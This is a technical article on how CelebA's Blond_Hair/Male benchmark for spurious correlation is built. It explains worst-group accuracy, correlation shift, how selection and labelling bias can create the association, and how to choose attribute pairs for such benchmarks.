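# Selection bias in face-attribute datasets and the use of attribute pairs to build correlation-shift benchmarks

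## Face attributes, groups and correlation shift: the basics

A face-attribute dataset is a collection of face photographs, each labelled for visible traits such as hair colour, eyeglasses or a smile. Researchers use these datasets to train image classifiers and to test whether a classifier meant to recognise one trait has come to depend on another that often appears with it. CelebA (CelebFaces Attributes) is a standard choice for that test. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2015) introduced it with 202,599 images of 10,177 celebrities, taken by professional photographers, and 40 yes/no labels per image.

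A commercial labelling company supplied CelebA's more than eight million labels. Each label describes an image rather than a person. CelebA has about twenty images per person, and an actor can be blond in one and brown-haired in another. The negative class of Blond_Hair contains every image not labelled blond, which normally includes those with CelebA's separate labels for black, brown or grey hair or for baldness. Male records what an annotator saw in the picture, which may not match what the person would report. Papers on CelebA call its two values "men" and "women".

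### One label, one cue, four groups

A classifier takes an image x and predicts a label y. Researchers usually test it by training it on some of the available images and counting its correct predictions on the rest. This procedure assumes that future images will be statistically similar to the training images. Under distribution shift, that assumption fails because the mix of images, or the relationship between labels and image content, differs between training and test time. A classifier can handle some shifts and fail under others, so a robustness benchmark needs a known kind of shift.

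*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) popularised a way of building a correlation-shift benchmark from CelebA. It uses Blond_Hair as the target attribute (y), which the model must predict, and Male as the spurious attribute (a), which is correlated with the label in training but which the benchmark's designer declares irrelevant to it. The designer decides that a hair-colour classifier ought to look at hair; nothing in the dataset marks sex as irrelevant to hair colour. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives "spurious" a more empirical reading, on which correlations count as spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift. The two readings usually pick out the same cases, but they can disagree, since a cue might have no bearing on what a label means and still be correlated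 with it everywhere.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still includes the task, with the same target and cue, among four widely used benchmarks for spurious correlation.

A group is one combination of target and spurious values, so two binary attributes give four groups. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, list the counts for the official training split, from which the percentages follow:

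| | Women | Men | Total | Women as share of row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 | 24,267 | 94% |
| Non-blond | 71,629 | 66,874 | 138,503 | 52% |
| Total | 94,509 | 68,261 | 162,770 | 58% |
| Blond as share of column | 24% | 2% | 15% | |

Along the first row the association looks overwhelming: 94% of the blond images show women. Down the columns it looks a good deal weaker, because only 24% of the women are blond, against 2% of the men. Both statements describe the same four counts, but they answer different questions. The row figure is P(a|y), the chance of each sex given the hair colour. The column figures are P(y|a), the chance of each hair colour given the sex, and these are what bear on a classifier's guess. (*SAGE* (2026), a paper on generating extra images for rare groups, puts the row figure as 6% of blond celebrities being male. The counts are of images, though, and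 the share among people could be different.)

Sex alone is a poor guide to hair colour in CelebA. Labelling every woman blond and every man non-blond would be right for about 50% of the official test images, while labelling everyone non-blond would be right for 87%. Sex is useful mainly as evidence that a man is not blond. This is why blond men are the benchmark's only minority group, meaning the group that breaks the training correlation and has the fewest images. Non-blond women also break the pattern "women are blond", but they are the largest group in the table. In Waterbirds, a companion benchmark that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so both backgrounds help predict the type of bird and two groups are rare.

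Bayes' rule shows roughly how strongly a person's sex can affect a classifier's guess about hair colour in CelebA. Non-blond images outnumber blond ones by 48 to 1 among the men and by about 3 to 1 among the women. Suppose the hair in a photograph is ambiguous, say light brown or washed out by a flash, and that such hair is equally informative for both sexes. "Blond" becomes the better guess for a woman once the visible evidence favours it by a little more than 3 to 1, but for a man the evidence has to favour it by more than 48 to 1, a threshold about fifteen times as high. A classifier that applies these different thresholds makes fewer mistakes on images that resemble the training set than one that doesn't, and the difference in thresholds becomes a disadvantage only when the proportions change.

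### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Ordinary training rewards exactly that double standard. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the model parameters θ that make the average loss over all n training examples as small as possible:

θ_ERM = arg min over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong or low-confidence answer on one image. Every image has equal weight, so the 1,387 blond men contribute 0.85% of the terms in the sum. The formula does not include a, so ERM treats a useful cue about sex the same way as a useful cue about hair.

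Average accuracy can also hide failure on a small group. It is the share of test images the classifier gets right, which equals the average of the group accuracies weighted by group size. The official test split has 19,962 images: 9,767 non-blond women, 7,535 non-blond men, 2,480 blond women and 180 blond men. A classifier that got all 180 blond men wrong and everything else right would still score 99.1%.

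Worst-group accuracy is the remedy in general use. Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, write it as a minimum over the groups g:

WGA(f) = min over g of Acc_g(f)

where Acc_g(f) is the accuracy of classifier f on group g. The classifier that misses every blond man has a worst-group accuracy of zero. Real models do better than this, though not by as much as one would hope: with ERM and standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8% average accuracy and 41.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. The lower figure corresponds to about 74 correct answers on 180 images. Correcting the other 106 would raise the average by roughly half a point, an improvement that could easily pass for noise in a comparison of average scores.

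Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that validation and test sets often contain the same spurious correlation as the training set, so routine evaluation doesn't reveal the problem and high average accuracy overstates how well the model will generalise. They also note that separate research communities study this problem under different names, including "shortcut learning" and "the Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to signals unrelated to the sums. A reader who searches for only one of these terms will miss much of the relevant work.

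Worst-group accuracy rests on very few images. The score for blond men in CelebA comes from 180 photographs, so a single photograph moves it by more than half a percentage point. Since CelebA has many photographs per person, the 180 may show far fewer than 180 men. Sagawa and colleagues could compose additional test images for the rare combinations in Waterbirds, but in CelebA they were limited to the photographs of blond men already in the dataset.

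Taking the minimum is also useful for reasons beyond fairness to the smallest group. Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any change in group proportions, as long as the images inside each group stay of the same kind. This is because accuracy on any mixture of the four groups is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, which cannot fall below the lowest of them. Sagawa and colleagues base their training objective on the same reasoning, since the worst loss over all possible mixtures of the groups equals the loss on the worst single group. The classifier that misses all blond men scores 99.1% on the official test split and 75% on a test set with four equal groups, and it would score zero on a test set of only blond men.

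### Correlation shift and diversity shift

A change in the group proportions can alter how strongly the spurious attribute goes with the label. When it does, the result is a correlation shift: a change between training and test in how the label depends on a feature that occurs in both. For an attribute pair the change is one in P(y|a),

P_train(y|a) ≠ P_test(y|a)

while the images within a group, P(x|y,a), keep the same distribution. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, build an artificial case with exactly this structure. In their training environment (a set of data with its own group proportions) the spurious attribute matches the label 90% of the time. In the test environment it matches 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Nothing else differs, so a drop in accuracy from one environment to the other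 must come from the model's use of the attribute.

CelebA's official training and test splits have similar group proportions. In the training split, 24% of women and 2% of men are blond, compared with 20% and 2% in the test split. Women make up 94% of the blond training images and 93% of the blond test images. Chakraborty and colleagues likewise describe the groups as about equally distributed across the splits. Training and testing on the official splits therefore creates almost no correlation shift in the data. Worst-group accuracy introduces the shift at scoring by judging the model on its least accurate group, which might be more common in a different population. A designer who wants the shift in the data itself has to draw new training or test sets with different group counts.

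*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of difference between training and test data, diversity shift and correlation shift. Both come from features that do not determine the label. A feature contributes to diversity shift if it occurs in only one of the two datasets, and to correlation shift if it occurs in both but the label depends on it differently in each.

Their experiments with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in artificial colours, include an example of each shift. In the correlation shift, red and green go with certain digits in training and with the opposite digits at test time, so the colours are familiar but their relation to the digits has changed. In the diversity shift, the test digits are blue, a colour that no training digit had. A model that fails on the reversed colours does so because it relied on a cue that was well supported in training,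 whereas a model that fails on blue does so because its training data included no blue digits.

An attribute pair from a single face dataset, like the reversed colours, is an example of correlation shift. All four combinations of sex and hair class occur in both training and test data, so Ye and colleagues count their modified version of CelebA among the datasets in which correlation shift dominates. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the distribution of the labels given the inputs does not. It attributes correlation shift to a latent variable, an unobserved factor that is correlated with both the label and some of the features.

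P(y|a) also changes when the overall share of blond images changes, even if the association between hair colour and sex stays the same. If every blond image in the training set appeared twice, the blond share would rise from 24% to 39% among women and from 2% to 4% among men, yet women would still account for 94% of the blond images. This is called label shift, a change in how common each label is. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye and colleagues exclude it by assuming that each label is equally common in training and test. A CelebA test set with four equal groups violates this assumption because it raises the blond share from 15% to 50% as well as removing the association with sex. To remove only the association, a designer would make the blond share 15% among both women and men.

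## Tracing where the correlations come from

A designer who changes the association between hair colour and sex in CelebA may be removing either an accident of how the images were collected or a pattern that also exists outside the dataset. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, advise researchers to reconstruct a dataset's full history, including how its makers chose and labelled the cases, before deciding what kind of mismatch to expect with other data. Earlier papers on face recognition describe most of CelebA's history.

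### From celebrities to photographs

CelebA's images were first collected to train systems for face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In *Hybrid Deep Learning for Face Verification*, Sun, Wang and Tang planned to test their system on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of 13,233 web photographs, so they needed training images of other people. They searched the web for the names of celebrities who do not appear in LFW and built CelebFaces, with 87,628 images of 5,436 people. *Deep Learning Face Representation from Predicting 10,000 Classes* (Sun, Wang and Tang, 2014) extended it to CelebFaces+, which also excludes everyone in LFW. Liu and colleagues then added attribute labels to CelebFaces+ to make CelebA.

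Selection begins with who becomes famous. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) reviews film research which found that major female characters cluster in their 20s and 30s and become rarer with age, while major male characters cluster in their 30s and 40s and stay on screen later in life. Because hair goes grey with age, this age difference alone could make hair colours differ between male and female film actors. Casting directors may also favour blond women for some roles, but the reviewed research is mainly about youth, makeup and dress, and supports a hair preference only indirectly.

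Professional photography is another possible source of the correlations. Liu and colleagues say that CelebA's professional pictures have a different distribution from MobileFaces, a set of 3,876 images that ordinary users took with mobile phones. Celebrities are often styled just before a professional shoot, so the hair colour in a picture may have been chosen for a role or an event. Liu and colleagues used MobileFaces only to test whether their system could locate faces, so their comparison does not show how much this styling affects hair colour in CelebA.

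The search engine then ranks the results for each name. According to *MS-Celeb-1M* (2016), which describes another celebrity dataset, the top result for a very famous person is typically a high-quality frontal picture. Some people drop out at this stage because search engines have no public image of them. *WebFace260M* (2021) describes a list of nearly 4 million names from the film database IMDb that shrank to 3 million for this reason. Face-detection software can exclude more images. According to *Clustering Millions of Faces by Identity* (2016), LFW's collectors kept only images in which software could detect a face. The same paper's experiments left out about 18% of the images in CASIA-WebFace, another celebrity dataset, because the software could not locate a face in them.

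The last filter is the number of images per person. A network that learns to recognise people needs several photographs of each, and LFW has more than 15 for only 85 of its 5,749 people. CelebFaces+ has about twenty per person, which favours people who are often photographed and gives most of the chosen celebrities similar weight. Other collectors gave more weight to more famous people. *WebFace260M* (2022), a later paper on the dataset of that name, reports downloading 200 images for each person in the top 10% and 25 for each in the bottom 40%. Under those quotas, the top 10% supply about 31% of the downloads. An association between hair colour and sex that held only among the most famous would therefore have more influence on WebFace260M than on CelebA.

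### How selection changes an association

None of these filters has to involve a decision about blond women or blond men. What matters is the rate at which each group gets through. Let s(y,a) be the chance that a case with target value y and spurious value a ends up in the dataset. The make-up of the dataset is then

P(y,a | selected) = P(y,a) · s(y,a) / P(selected)

where P(selected) is the overall inclusion rate and is the same for all four groups. The odds ratio is a convenient way to compare the association before and after selection. It is the odds that a woman is blond divided by the odds that a man is, and it equals 1 when hair colour and sex are independent. In the subscripts below, the first digit is 1 for blond and 0 for non-blond, and the second is 1 for women and 0 for men (the reverse of CelebA's coding of Male). So s₁₀ is the inclusion rate of blond men. The overall rate cancels,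 which leaves

OR_selected = OR_population × (s₁₁ · s₀₀) / (s₁₀ · s₀₁)

The fraction on the right, the selection multiplier, captures the whole effect of selection on the odds ratio.

An invented population of 10,000 people illustrates the formula. Half are women, and 10% of each sex are blond, so the odds ratio is 1. The table applies two sets of inclusion rates to this population.

| | Population | Rates A | Sample A | Rates B | Sample B |
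|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 500 | 6% | 30 | 6% | 30 |
| Non-blond women | 4,500 | 2% | 90 | 2% | 90 |
| Blond men | 500 | 1% | 5 | 3% | 15 |
| Non-blond men | 4,500 | 2% | 90 | 1% | 45 |
| Odds ratio | 1 | | 6 | | 1 |

In sample A, 25% of the women and 5% of the men are blond, and women make up 86% of the blond people. The odds ratio is (30 · 90) / (5 · 90) = 6, which equals the selection multiplier, (6% · 2%) / (1% · 2%). Sex is therefore useful evidence about hair color for a classifier trained on this sample, although the two are independent in the population.

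Sample B is just as unrepresentative in other respects. Blond people are three times as likely to be included as non-blond people of the same sex, and women are twice as likely as men with the same hair. The sample is therefore 25% blond instead of 10%, and two-thirds female instead of half, but the blond share is 25% among both women and men. The inclusion rates factor into a part for hair and a part for sex, s(y,a) = u(y) · v(a), and both parts cancel in the multiplier. The converse also holds: if all four rates are positive and the multiplier is 1, then s₁₁ = s₁₀ · s₀₁ / s₀₀, so the rates factor. Selection therefore creates a correlation between independent attributes only when the inclusion rates do not factor.

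The formula extends to a chain of filters. A case has to pass every stage, so its overall inclusion rate is the product of its rates at each stage, where each rate is taken among the cases that passed the earlier stages. The selection multipliers of the stages therefore multiply too. If two attributes start out independent, four filters that each double the odds ratio would raise it from 1 to 16, though a later filter could also cancel the effect of an earlier one. Some of CelebA's filters select people and others select photographs, and a person's hair colour can change between photographs. The algebra is still exact if the starting population consists of photographs.

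### Conditioning on a common effect

Causal diagrams can also describe this arithmetic. If hair colour and sex both influence whether a photograph enters the dataset, inclusion is a common effect of the two, called a collider because two arrows in the diagram meet at it. Studying only the included photographs holds the collider fixed, which usually makes its causes dependent on each other. Castro and colleagues describe this collider bias as the classic case of selection bias and compare it to Berkson's paradox.

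Price (2026), in *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias*, gives a simple example before turning to quantum physics. Price starts with two independent binary variables whose four combinations are equally likely, and discards every case in which both equal 1. Among the remaining cases, a 1 in either variable guarantees a 0 in the other. In the notation above, s₁₁ is zero, and so is the odds ratio. The variables are the binary digits of π and e, which have no causes, so the example shows that selection can produce a correlation without a collider in the strict sense.

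Whether two attributes of people are independent before selection is usually open to dispute. *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) uses a pair whose independence is fairly easy to accept, birth date and sex. A Wikipedia biography requires some fame, and fame requires resources that women had less access to than men, though the gap has narrowed over time. Among people with biographies, those born later are therefore more likely to be women. McMilin tested whether language models had learned this pattern by having BERT and RoBERTa fill in the missing pronoun in simple sentences about someone being, for instance, a teenager in 1953. The probability of a female pronoun rose with the year, with correlation coefficients above 0.75. This result is consistent with the explanation but does not isolate Wikipedia's effect, because, as McMilin acknowledges,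 many selection pressures act on the models' training text.

McMilin treats the cases in which selecting on a common effect leaves its causes independent as trivial exceptions. These cases deserve more attention for photographs, because the inclusion rate is a product of one term per attribute whenever the two attributes act at separate stages. A magazine might print more pictures of women than of men, and a search engine might then rank pictures of blond people higher to the same degree for both sexes. Both attributes would affect inclusion, as they do in sample B, but the included pictures would show no new association. The dependence appears among the people left out. The 9,820 who did not enter sample B have an odds ratio of 0.98.

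### The size of the association in CelebA

In CelebA's training split, the odds that a woman is blond are 22,880 to 71,629, and the odds that a man is blond are 1,387 to 66,874. The odds ratio is

OR = (22,880 · 66,874) / (1,387 · 71,629) ≈ 15.4

A second common measure is the phi coefficient, the ordinary Pearson correlation applied to two yes/no variables. It divides the difference between the two products by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

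φ = (22,880 · 66,874 − 1,387 · 71,629) / √(24,267 · 138,503 · 94,509 · 68,261) ≈ 0.31

The correlation of 0.31 between being blond and being a woman is about 86% of the highest value possible for this pair in CelebA. Phi can reach 1 only when two attributes are equally common, but 15% of the training images show blond people and 58% show women. With those totals, phi could not exceed 0.36 even if there were no blond men. Some other pairs have stronger correlations. Over all the images, Park and He found correlations with Male of −0.79 for Wearing_Lipstick and −0.67 for Heavy_Makeup. Ranking attribute pairs by phi alone would therefore underrate the link between blond hair and gender.

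The official test split gives a lower odds ratio, about 10.6, and a phi of 0.26. The group percentages are similar in the two splits, but the odds ratio is sensitive to small changes in a rare group, and blond men are 2.3% of the men in the test split and 2.0% in the training split. Liu and colleagues divided CelebA by person, with about eight thousand people in the training split and one thousand in the test split. If each blond man in the test split contributed twenty blond pictures, the 180 images would show only nine men. Assigning a few people to one split rather than the other can therefore change the association noticeably, even though nobody selected them for their hair.

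### Selecting on one attribute or on both

Castro and colleagues sort selection by what it depends on. Random selection introduces no bias, while selection on the target alone changes how common each label is. Selection that depends jointly on the target and the image can create a spurious association. The same categories apply to an attribute pair, with the spurious attribute in place of the image.

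Suppose first that inclusion depends only on a. Then s(y,a) = v(a), and this factor cancels from P(y|a), so the share of blond images within each sex does not change. For example, deleting a random half of the men from CelebA's training split would still leave about 2% of the remaining men blond and the odds ratio at 15.4. Women's share of the blond images would rise from 94% to 97% and phi would fall from 0.31 to 0.25, even though the relation between sex and hair colour had not changed. The odds ratio is therefore safer for comparing datasets with different proportions of men and women.

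Selection that depends only on y, such as doubling every blond image, produces label shift and leaves the odds ratio unchanged. When selection depends on both attributes but each group's inclusion rate is the product of a separate rate for each attribute, as in sample B, the share of women also changes, but the odds ratio still does not. The association itself changes only when the inclusion rates do not factor in this way. A designer who wants a correlation shift without label shift or a change in the share of women has to choose group counts that produce such rates.

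If a photo editor chooses images only by looking at them, inclusion in the dataset is independent of the label given the image, as Castro and colleagues point out. P(y|x), the relation a classifier is trained to learn, is therefore the same inside and outside the dataset. The training objective is still biased because some kinds of image are overrepresented, and a classifier with limited data or capacity may fit those at the expense of others. The editor's choices can also change which images each group contains. If magazines print blond men mainly when their hair is strikingly pale, CelebA contains fewer blond men than it otherwise would, and those it contains are unusually easy to recognise as blond. Attribute-pair benchmarks leave out this change within groups because their model of correlation shift keeps the images in each group fixed.

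### How much of the correlation is selection bias

It is tempting to attribute CelebA's whole odds ratio to biased collection. Price's minimal criterion for selection bias shows why this doesn't follow: the correlation in the selected sample has to differ from the correlation in some larger collection from which the sample came. A strong correlation inside CelebA does not satisfy the criterion by itself. Some of it may already exist among people in general, and some may arise when annotators turn pictures into labels. The observed odds ratio is a product of three factors:

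15.4 = OR_population × selection multiplier × labelling multiplier

The labelling multiplier is the odds ratio computed from the labels divided by the odds ratio that the true hair colours and sexes in the same images would give. CelebA provides only the number on the left side of the equation, not the three on the right.

The population factor may well be above 1. CelebA's labels describe hair as it looks in the picture, so hair dyed blond counts as blond. If women bleach their hair more often than men do, the association between blond hair and women already exists in the population, before any photographer or search engine plays a part. The next table uses several invented population figures to show how much of the association would be left for selection and labelling to explain.

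| Blond share, women | Blond share, men | Population odds ratio | Combined multiplier needed to reach 15.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.0 | 15.4 |
| 15% | 8% | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| 20% | 6% | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 24% | 2% | 15.5 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 2% | 21.0 | 0.7 |

Fairly modest differences between women and men account for a good part of the 15.4. In the third row, the population contributes as much as selection and labelling together. In the last row, CelebA's association is weaker than the population's, so selection or labelling must have reduced it. Price uses mice to show how selection can hide a correlation. Different faults in the genes for white hair cause two rare diseases, so both diseases occur only in white mice and are correlated across mice of all colours. A laboratory that breeds only white mice sees no correlation, because all its mice have those genes.

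The answer also depends on the population being considered. Blond hair is far more common in some parts of the world than in others, and fashions in dyeing change. CelebA might overstate the association relative to all adults but match it closely among film actors. A claim that the dataset is biased is incomplete unless it names the population the dataset is supposed to represent.

Labelling may or may not have contributed to the correlation between blond hair and sex. Park and He note that CelebA's documentation gives limited information about who assigned the labels or how they resolved ambiguous cases. Annotators have to draw a line somewhere between blond and light brown. If hair colour and sex are independent, drawing the same line for both sexes cannot create an association, but accepting darker hair as blond on women than on men can.

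Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and each group includes 50 people with plainly blond hair and 150 with borderline blond hair. If annotators label 100 of the borderline women blond but only 50 of the borderline men, the dataset will show 150 blond women and 100 blond men, an odds ratio of about 1.6, even though the true hair colours are the same in both groups and nobody was excluded. Such differences in labelling could also affect CelebA, since *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) found at least 95% consistency between independent annotations for only 12 of the 40 attributes. But labelling would have to be far more lopsided than in this example to produce an odds ratio of 15 on its own.

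More images from the same source would not separate the factors. *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) cites a theorem that researchers can recover the unbiased relation between an input and a label from selected data alone only if selection is independent of the label once the input is known. Otherwise, they need further assumptions or outside data. With sex as the input and hair colour as the label, that condition fails whenever blond and non-blond people of the same sex have different chances of inclusion. For CelebA, the outside data would have to include at least the proportions of women and men who are blond in the population of interest, with dyed hair counted as it is in the photographs.

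### Checking the pair in other face datasets

A second dataset helps only if it has labels for both attributes and went through different filters. Few well-known datasets meet both conditions. The table draws on the dataset descriptions by Liu and colleagues, in *WebFace260M*, and in *MAAD-Face* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020).

| Dataset | Labels for hair colour and sex | Value as a check on CelebA |
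|---|---|---|
| LFWA | Both, from the same company and the same list of forty attributes | Different people, but also celebrities photographed by professionals |
| LFW's older attribute labels | Both, as scores from automatic classifiers | Weak: 72% overall agreement with human evaluators |
| MAAD-Face | Both, transferred mainly from CelebA by a classifier | Circular |
| WebFace42M | Sex but not hair colour | None for this pair |
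| ColorFeret, Morph, Adience | Sex but not hair colour | None for this pair |

LFWA, the closest comparison, adds CelebA's attributes to LFW's 13,233 images. Sun, Wang and Tang (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification*, confirm that nobody in LFW appears in CelebFaces+. Since one company labelled both sets, a large difference between their odds ratios would point to the choice of people and pictures more than to the annotators. Similar odds ratios would be harder to interpret, because both collections began with famous people and web searches, which could have distorted them in the same way, and the same annotators' habits could affect both. LFW also has a single image for 4,069 of its 5,749 people, whereas CelebA has about twenty for each. A fair comparison would weight people equally in both datasets or use one picture of each person.

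MAAD-Face is unsuitable as a check, despite its 3.3 million images of over 9,000 people, because its labels come from classifiers trained on other face datasets. Terhörst and colleagues trained one classifier on CelebA and another on LFW, then applied them to images from the existing dataset VGGFace2. They ran each classifier 100 times per image with random parts of the network switched off, scored the predictions for confidence and consistency, and left a label undefined when the score fell below a threshold. Both Blond_Hair and Male come mainly from CelebA. If the CelebA classifier was less likely to label a man blond than a woman with similar hair, the new labels would have the same bias. The classifier might also be less confident about blond men than about blond women, and the threshold would then remove blond men disproportionately and strengthen the association further.

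The quality check in MAAD-Face does not rule out a sizeable error rate for blond men. Three human evaluators examined 50 positive and 50 negative images for each attribute, and their judgements matched the Blond_Hair labels on all 100. If blond images in MAAD-Face have about the same sex ratio as in CelebA, the 50 positive images would include only about three men. The negative images could reveal blond men whom the classifier had missed, but such men are probably rare among images labelled as not blond.

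Better evidence would come from a sample of ordinary people with known inclusion rates, photographed without special styling and labelled by annotators who follow CelebA's practice. Dividing CelebA's odds ratio by that sample's would estimate the selection multiplier, provided that the annotators labelled both sets of pictures the same way. Estimating the annotators' contribution would require a second experiment, in which they judged hair colour in CelebA's images with the faces covered. That experiment would still be imperfect, because hair length and style often suggest a person's sex even with the face covered.

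## Choosing the label and the spurious attribute

CelebA's 40 labels give 1,560 ordered pairs of target and spurious attribute. According to *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), any two of them can form a correlation-shift dataset, and its own experiments pair No_Beard with Wearing_Hat and Smiling with Wearing_Necktie. By resampling the images, a designer can make almost any two attributes go together. A model's score on the result is informative about spurious correlation only under four conditions:

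1. A person can judge the target from the image without knowing the spurious attribute.
2. The spurious attribute is easy for a model to learn, preferably easier than the target.
3. The two attributes are correlated in the training data.
4. All four groups contain enough images for training and scoring.

### Targets that mean the same for women and men

Let h stand for whatever the target is about, such as the hair in the picture. The first condition then amounts to

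P(y | h, a) = P(y | h)

so that two people with the same hair get the same label whatever their sex. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, checked this informally for 26 CelebA attributes by looking through sets of examples. They sorted the attributes into three categories.

| Category | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Inconsistently labelled | Straight hair, wavy hair, big lips, big nose, oval face, pale skin |
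| Gender-dependent | Young, attractive, arched eyebrows, bushy eyebrows, pointy nose, receding hairline |
| Gender-independent | Bangs, black hair, blond hair, brown hair, grey hair, chubby, earrings, bags under eyes, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, mouth slightly open, narrow eyes, smiling, wearing a hat |

The researchers who categorized the attributes called one inconsistent when they often disagreed with its labels and could not tell positive examples from negative ones. Most noses in CelebA, for instance, are neither clearly big nor clearly not big, and different annotators seem to have labelled the in-between cases differently. For gender-dependent attributes, the standard appears to shift with perceived gender. The men labelled young look much older than the women labelled young, and some look older than women labelled not young. An attribute is gender-independent if annotators appear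 to have applied the same standard to men and women, even if it is much more common in one gender. Blond hair and earrings are both in this category, although blond hair is strongly associated with women and 97% of the images with earrings show women.

Three researchers judged the categories by eye, but one of their experiments gives some support. They generated synthetic faces from vectors of random numbers. To make pairs of faces that differed in gender but not in the target attribute, they needed a boundary in the vector space between faces with the attribute and faces without it. They tried a single boundary for everyone and then a separate one for each gender, and measured how much the resulting classifiers' miss rates differed between women and men. Separate boundaries cut the difference from 21.4 to 17.2 points for gender-dependent attributes, but only from 13.9 to 13.1 for gender-independent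 ones. One would expect this if annotators used different standards for women and men, but the evidence is weak because the error bars are about four points.

If the standard for assigning the target label depends on gender, resampling can't fix the benchmark. For example, if annotators hold women to a stricter standard of youth, the best possible prediction of their labels uses gender, even on a test set with four equal groups. A model that uses gender this way has learned the labelling convention correctly, but the benchmark counts this as a failure of robustness.

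### Cues that a model will prefer

A correlation in the training data does no harm if the model does not learn to rely on it. Following Nam and colleagues, Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*, distinguish benign from malignant biases. A bias is malignant when the cue is easier to learn than the target, so the model learns the cue first. When the target is easier, the model relies on the target's own features and the bias is benign.

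Ramaswamy and colleagues measured which of two attributes is easier by training a classifier on images where either attribute was enough to get every answer right. For hats and glasses, for example, half the training images had both and half had neither. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of images with each of the four combinations, and checked which attribute its predictions followed more closely. They repeated this with a second training set, in which every image had either a hat or glasses but not both. They called an attribute easier only if the predictions followed it more closely both times.

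Models relied on gender over every other attribute tested except eyeglasses and hats, which makes Male a strong choice of cue for nearly any target in CelebA. They relied on Young over only four others, so a benchmark with Young as the spurious attribute may produce little failure however strong the correlation. Delzer and Bender call gender arguably the most complex cue in their collection of tasks and expected models to exploit it less than the others. The two results are compatible because their comparison includes artificial cues such as a watermark stamped on the image, which is easier to learn than gender, even though gender is easy for a facial attribute.

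The spurious attribute also has to be visible in the image. Ramaswamy and colleagues left out Wearing_Necklace because their cropped images did not show the neck. The same crop would hide most neckties, so anyone who reuses the Smiling/Wearing_Necktie pair should first check that their images show the neck.

### Five pairs with Male as the cue

The table applies the conditions to five targets that researchers have paired with Male. The accuracies come from ordinary image classifiers, one per target, that Seo, Lee and Han (2021) trained for *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*. Group-balanced accuracy is the plain average of the four group accuracies.

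| Target | Same standard for women and men? | Association with Male | Smallest group | Group-balanced accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond_Hair | Apparently | Odds ratio 15.4 | Blond men, 0.9% of images | 80.4% | 41.0% |
| Heavy_Makeup | Not examined | Correlation −0.67 | Men with heavy makeup, under 0.5% | 71.2% | 17.4% |
| Wearing_Lipstick | Not examined | Correlation −0.79 | Men with lipstick, under 0.5% | 73.9% | 31.4% |
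| Young | No | Odds ratio 3.3 | Older women, about 9% | 78.2% | 52.8% |
| Attractive | No | Odds ratio 5.5 | Attractive men, about 12% | 76.1% | 63.6% |

Of the five attributes, only Blond_Hair passes all four tests, and it passes the last one narrowly, with 180 blond men available for evaluation.

Wearing_Lipstick has the strongest correlation with Male of all CelebA's attributes. Park and He found a coefficient of 0.79 in the human labels, and *Attention IoU* (2025) reports 0.88 when a model's predictions replace those labels. Such a strong correlation leaves very few men with lipstick. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept only attributes that occur in 1% to 99% of each gender's images. Neither lipstick nor heavy makeup is on their list, so fewer than 1% of the men have either, which is fewer than 683 images in the training split.

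The other group that breaks the pattern, women without lipstick, is much larger than the correlation might suggest. If no man wore lipstick, the squared correlation would equal the odds of lipstick divided by the odds of being a woman. With 58% women and a correlation of 0.79, about 46% of the images would show lipstick, and a fifth of the women would have none. By the same calculation, a third of the women would have no heavy makeup. Both pairs therefore have a single rare group, as Blond_Hair/Male does, but theirs is rarer.

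Young/Male has plenty of images. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022), women are 39.5% of the people labelled old and men are 31.6% of those labelled young. Women accounted for 55.0% of the errors that a model trained on the unaltered dataset made on old people, and men accounted for 57.1% of its errors on young people. The model therefore misclassified old women about 1.9 times as often as old men, and young men about 2.9 times as often as young women. We would expect these gaps if the model used gender as a cue for age, but the labels could also produce them. If annotators call men young at ages when they would no longer call women young, young men are also harder to recognise as young from their faces, and the error rates would differ even for a model that ignored gender.

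Attractive raises the same difficulty more sharply, because no fact about a face makes the label right or wrong. Rajabi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues (2022), in *Through a fair looking-glass*, found that 67.9% of the women and 27.9% of the men in their training set were labelled attractive. Park and He's analysis suggests that this gap reflects different standards for women and men, not only differences in styling. They grouped CelebA's attributes into bundles that tend to occur together and estimated how each bundle changes the odds of the label. Compared with a youthful bundle with makeup, a bundle of signs of age, facial hair and formal dress lowered the odds far more for women than for men. A classifier needs some estimate of gender to reproduce such a judgement, so the task is better suited to auditing the labels than to testing robustness.

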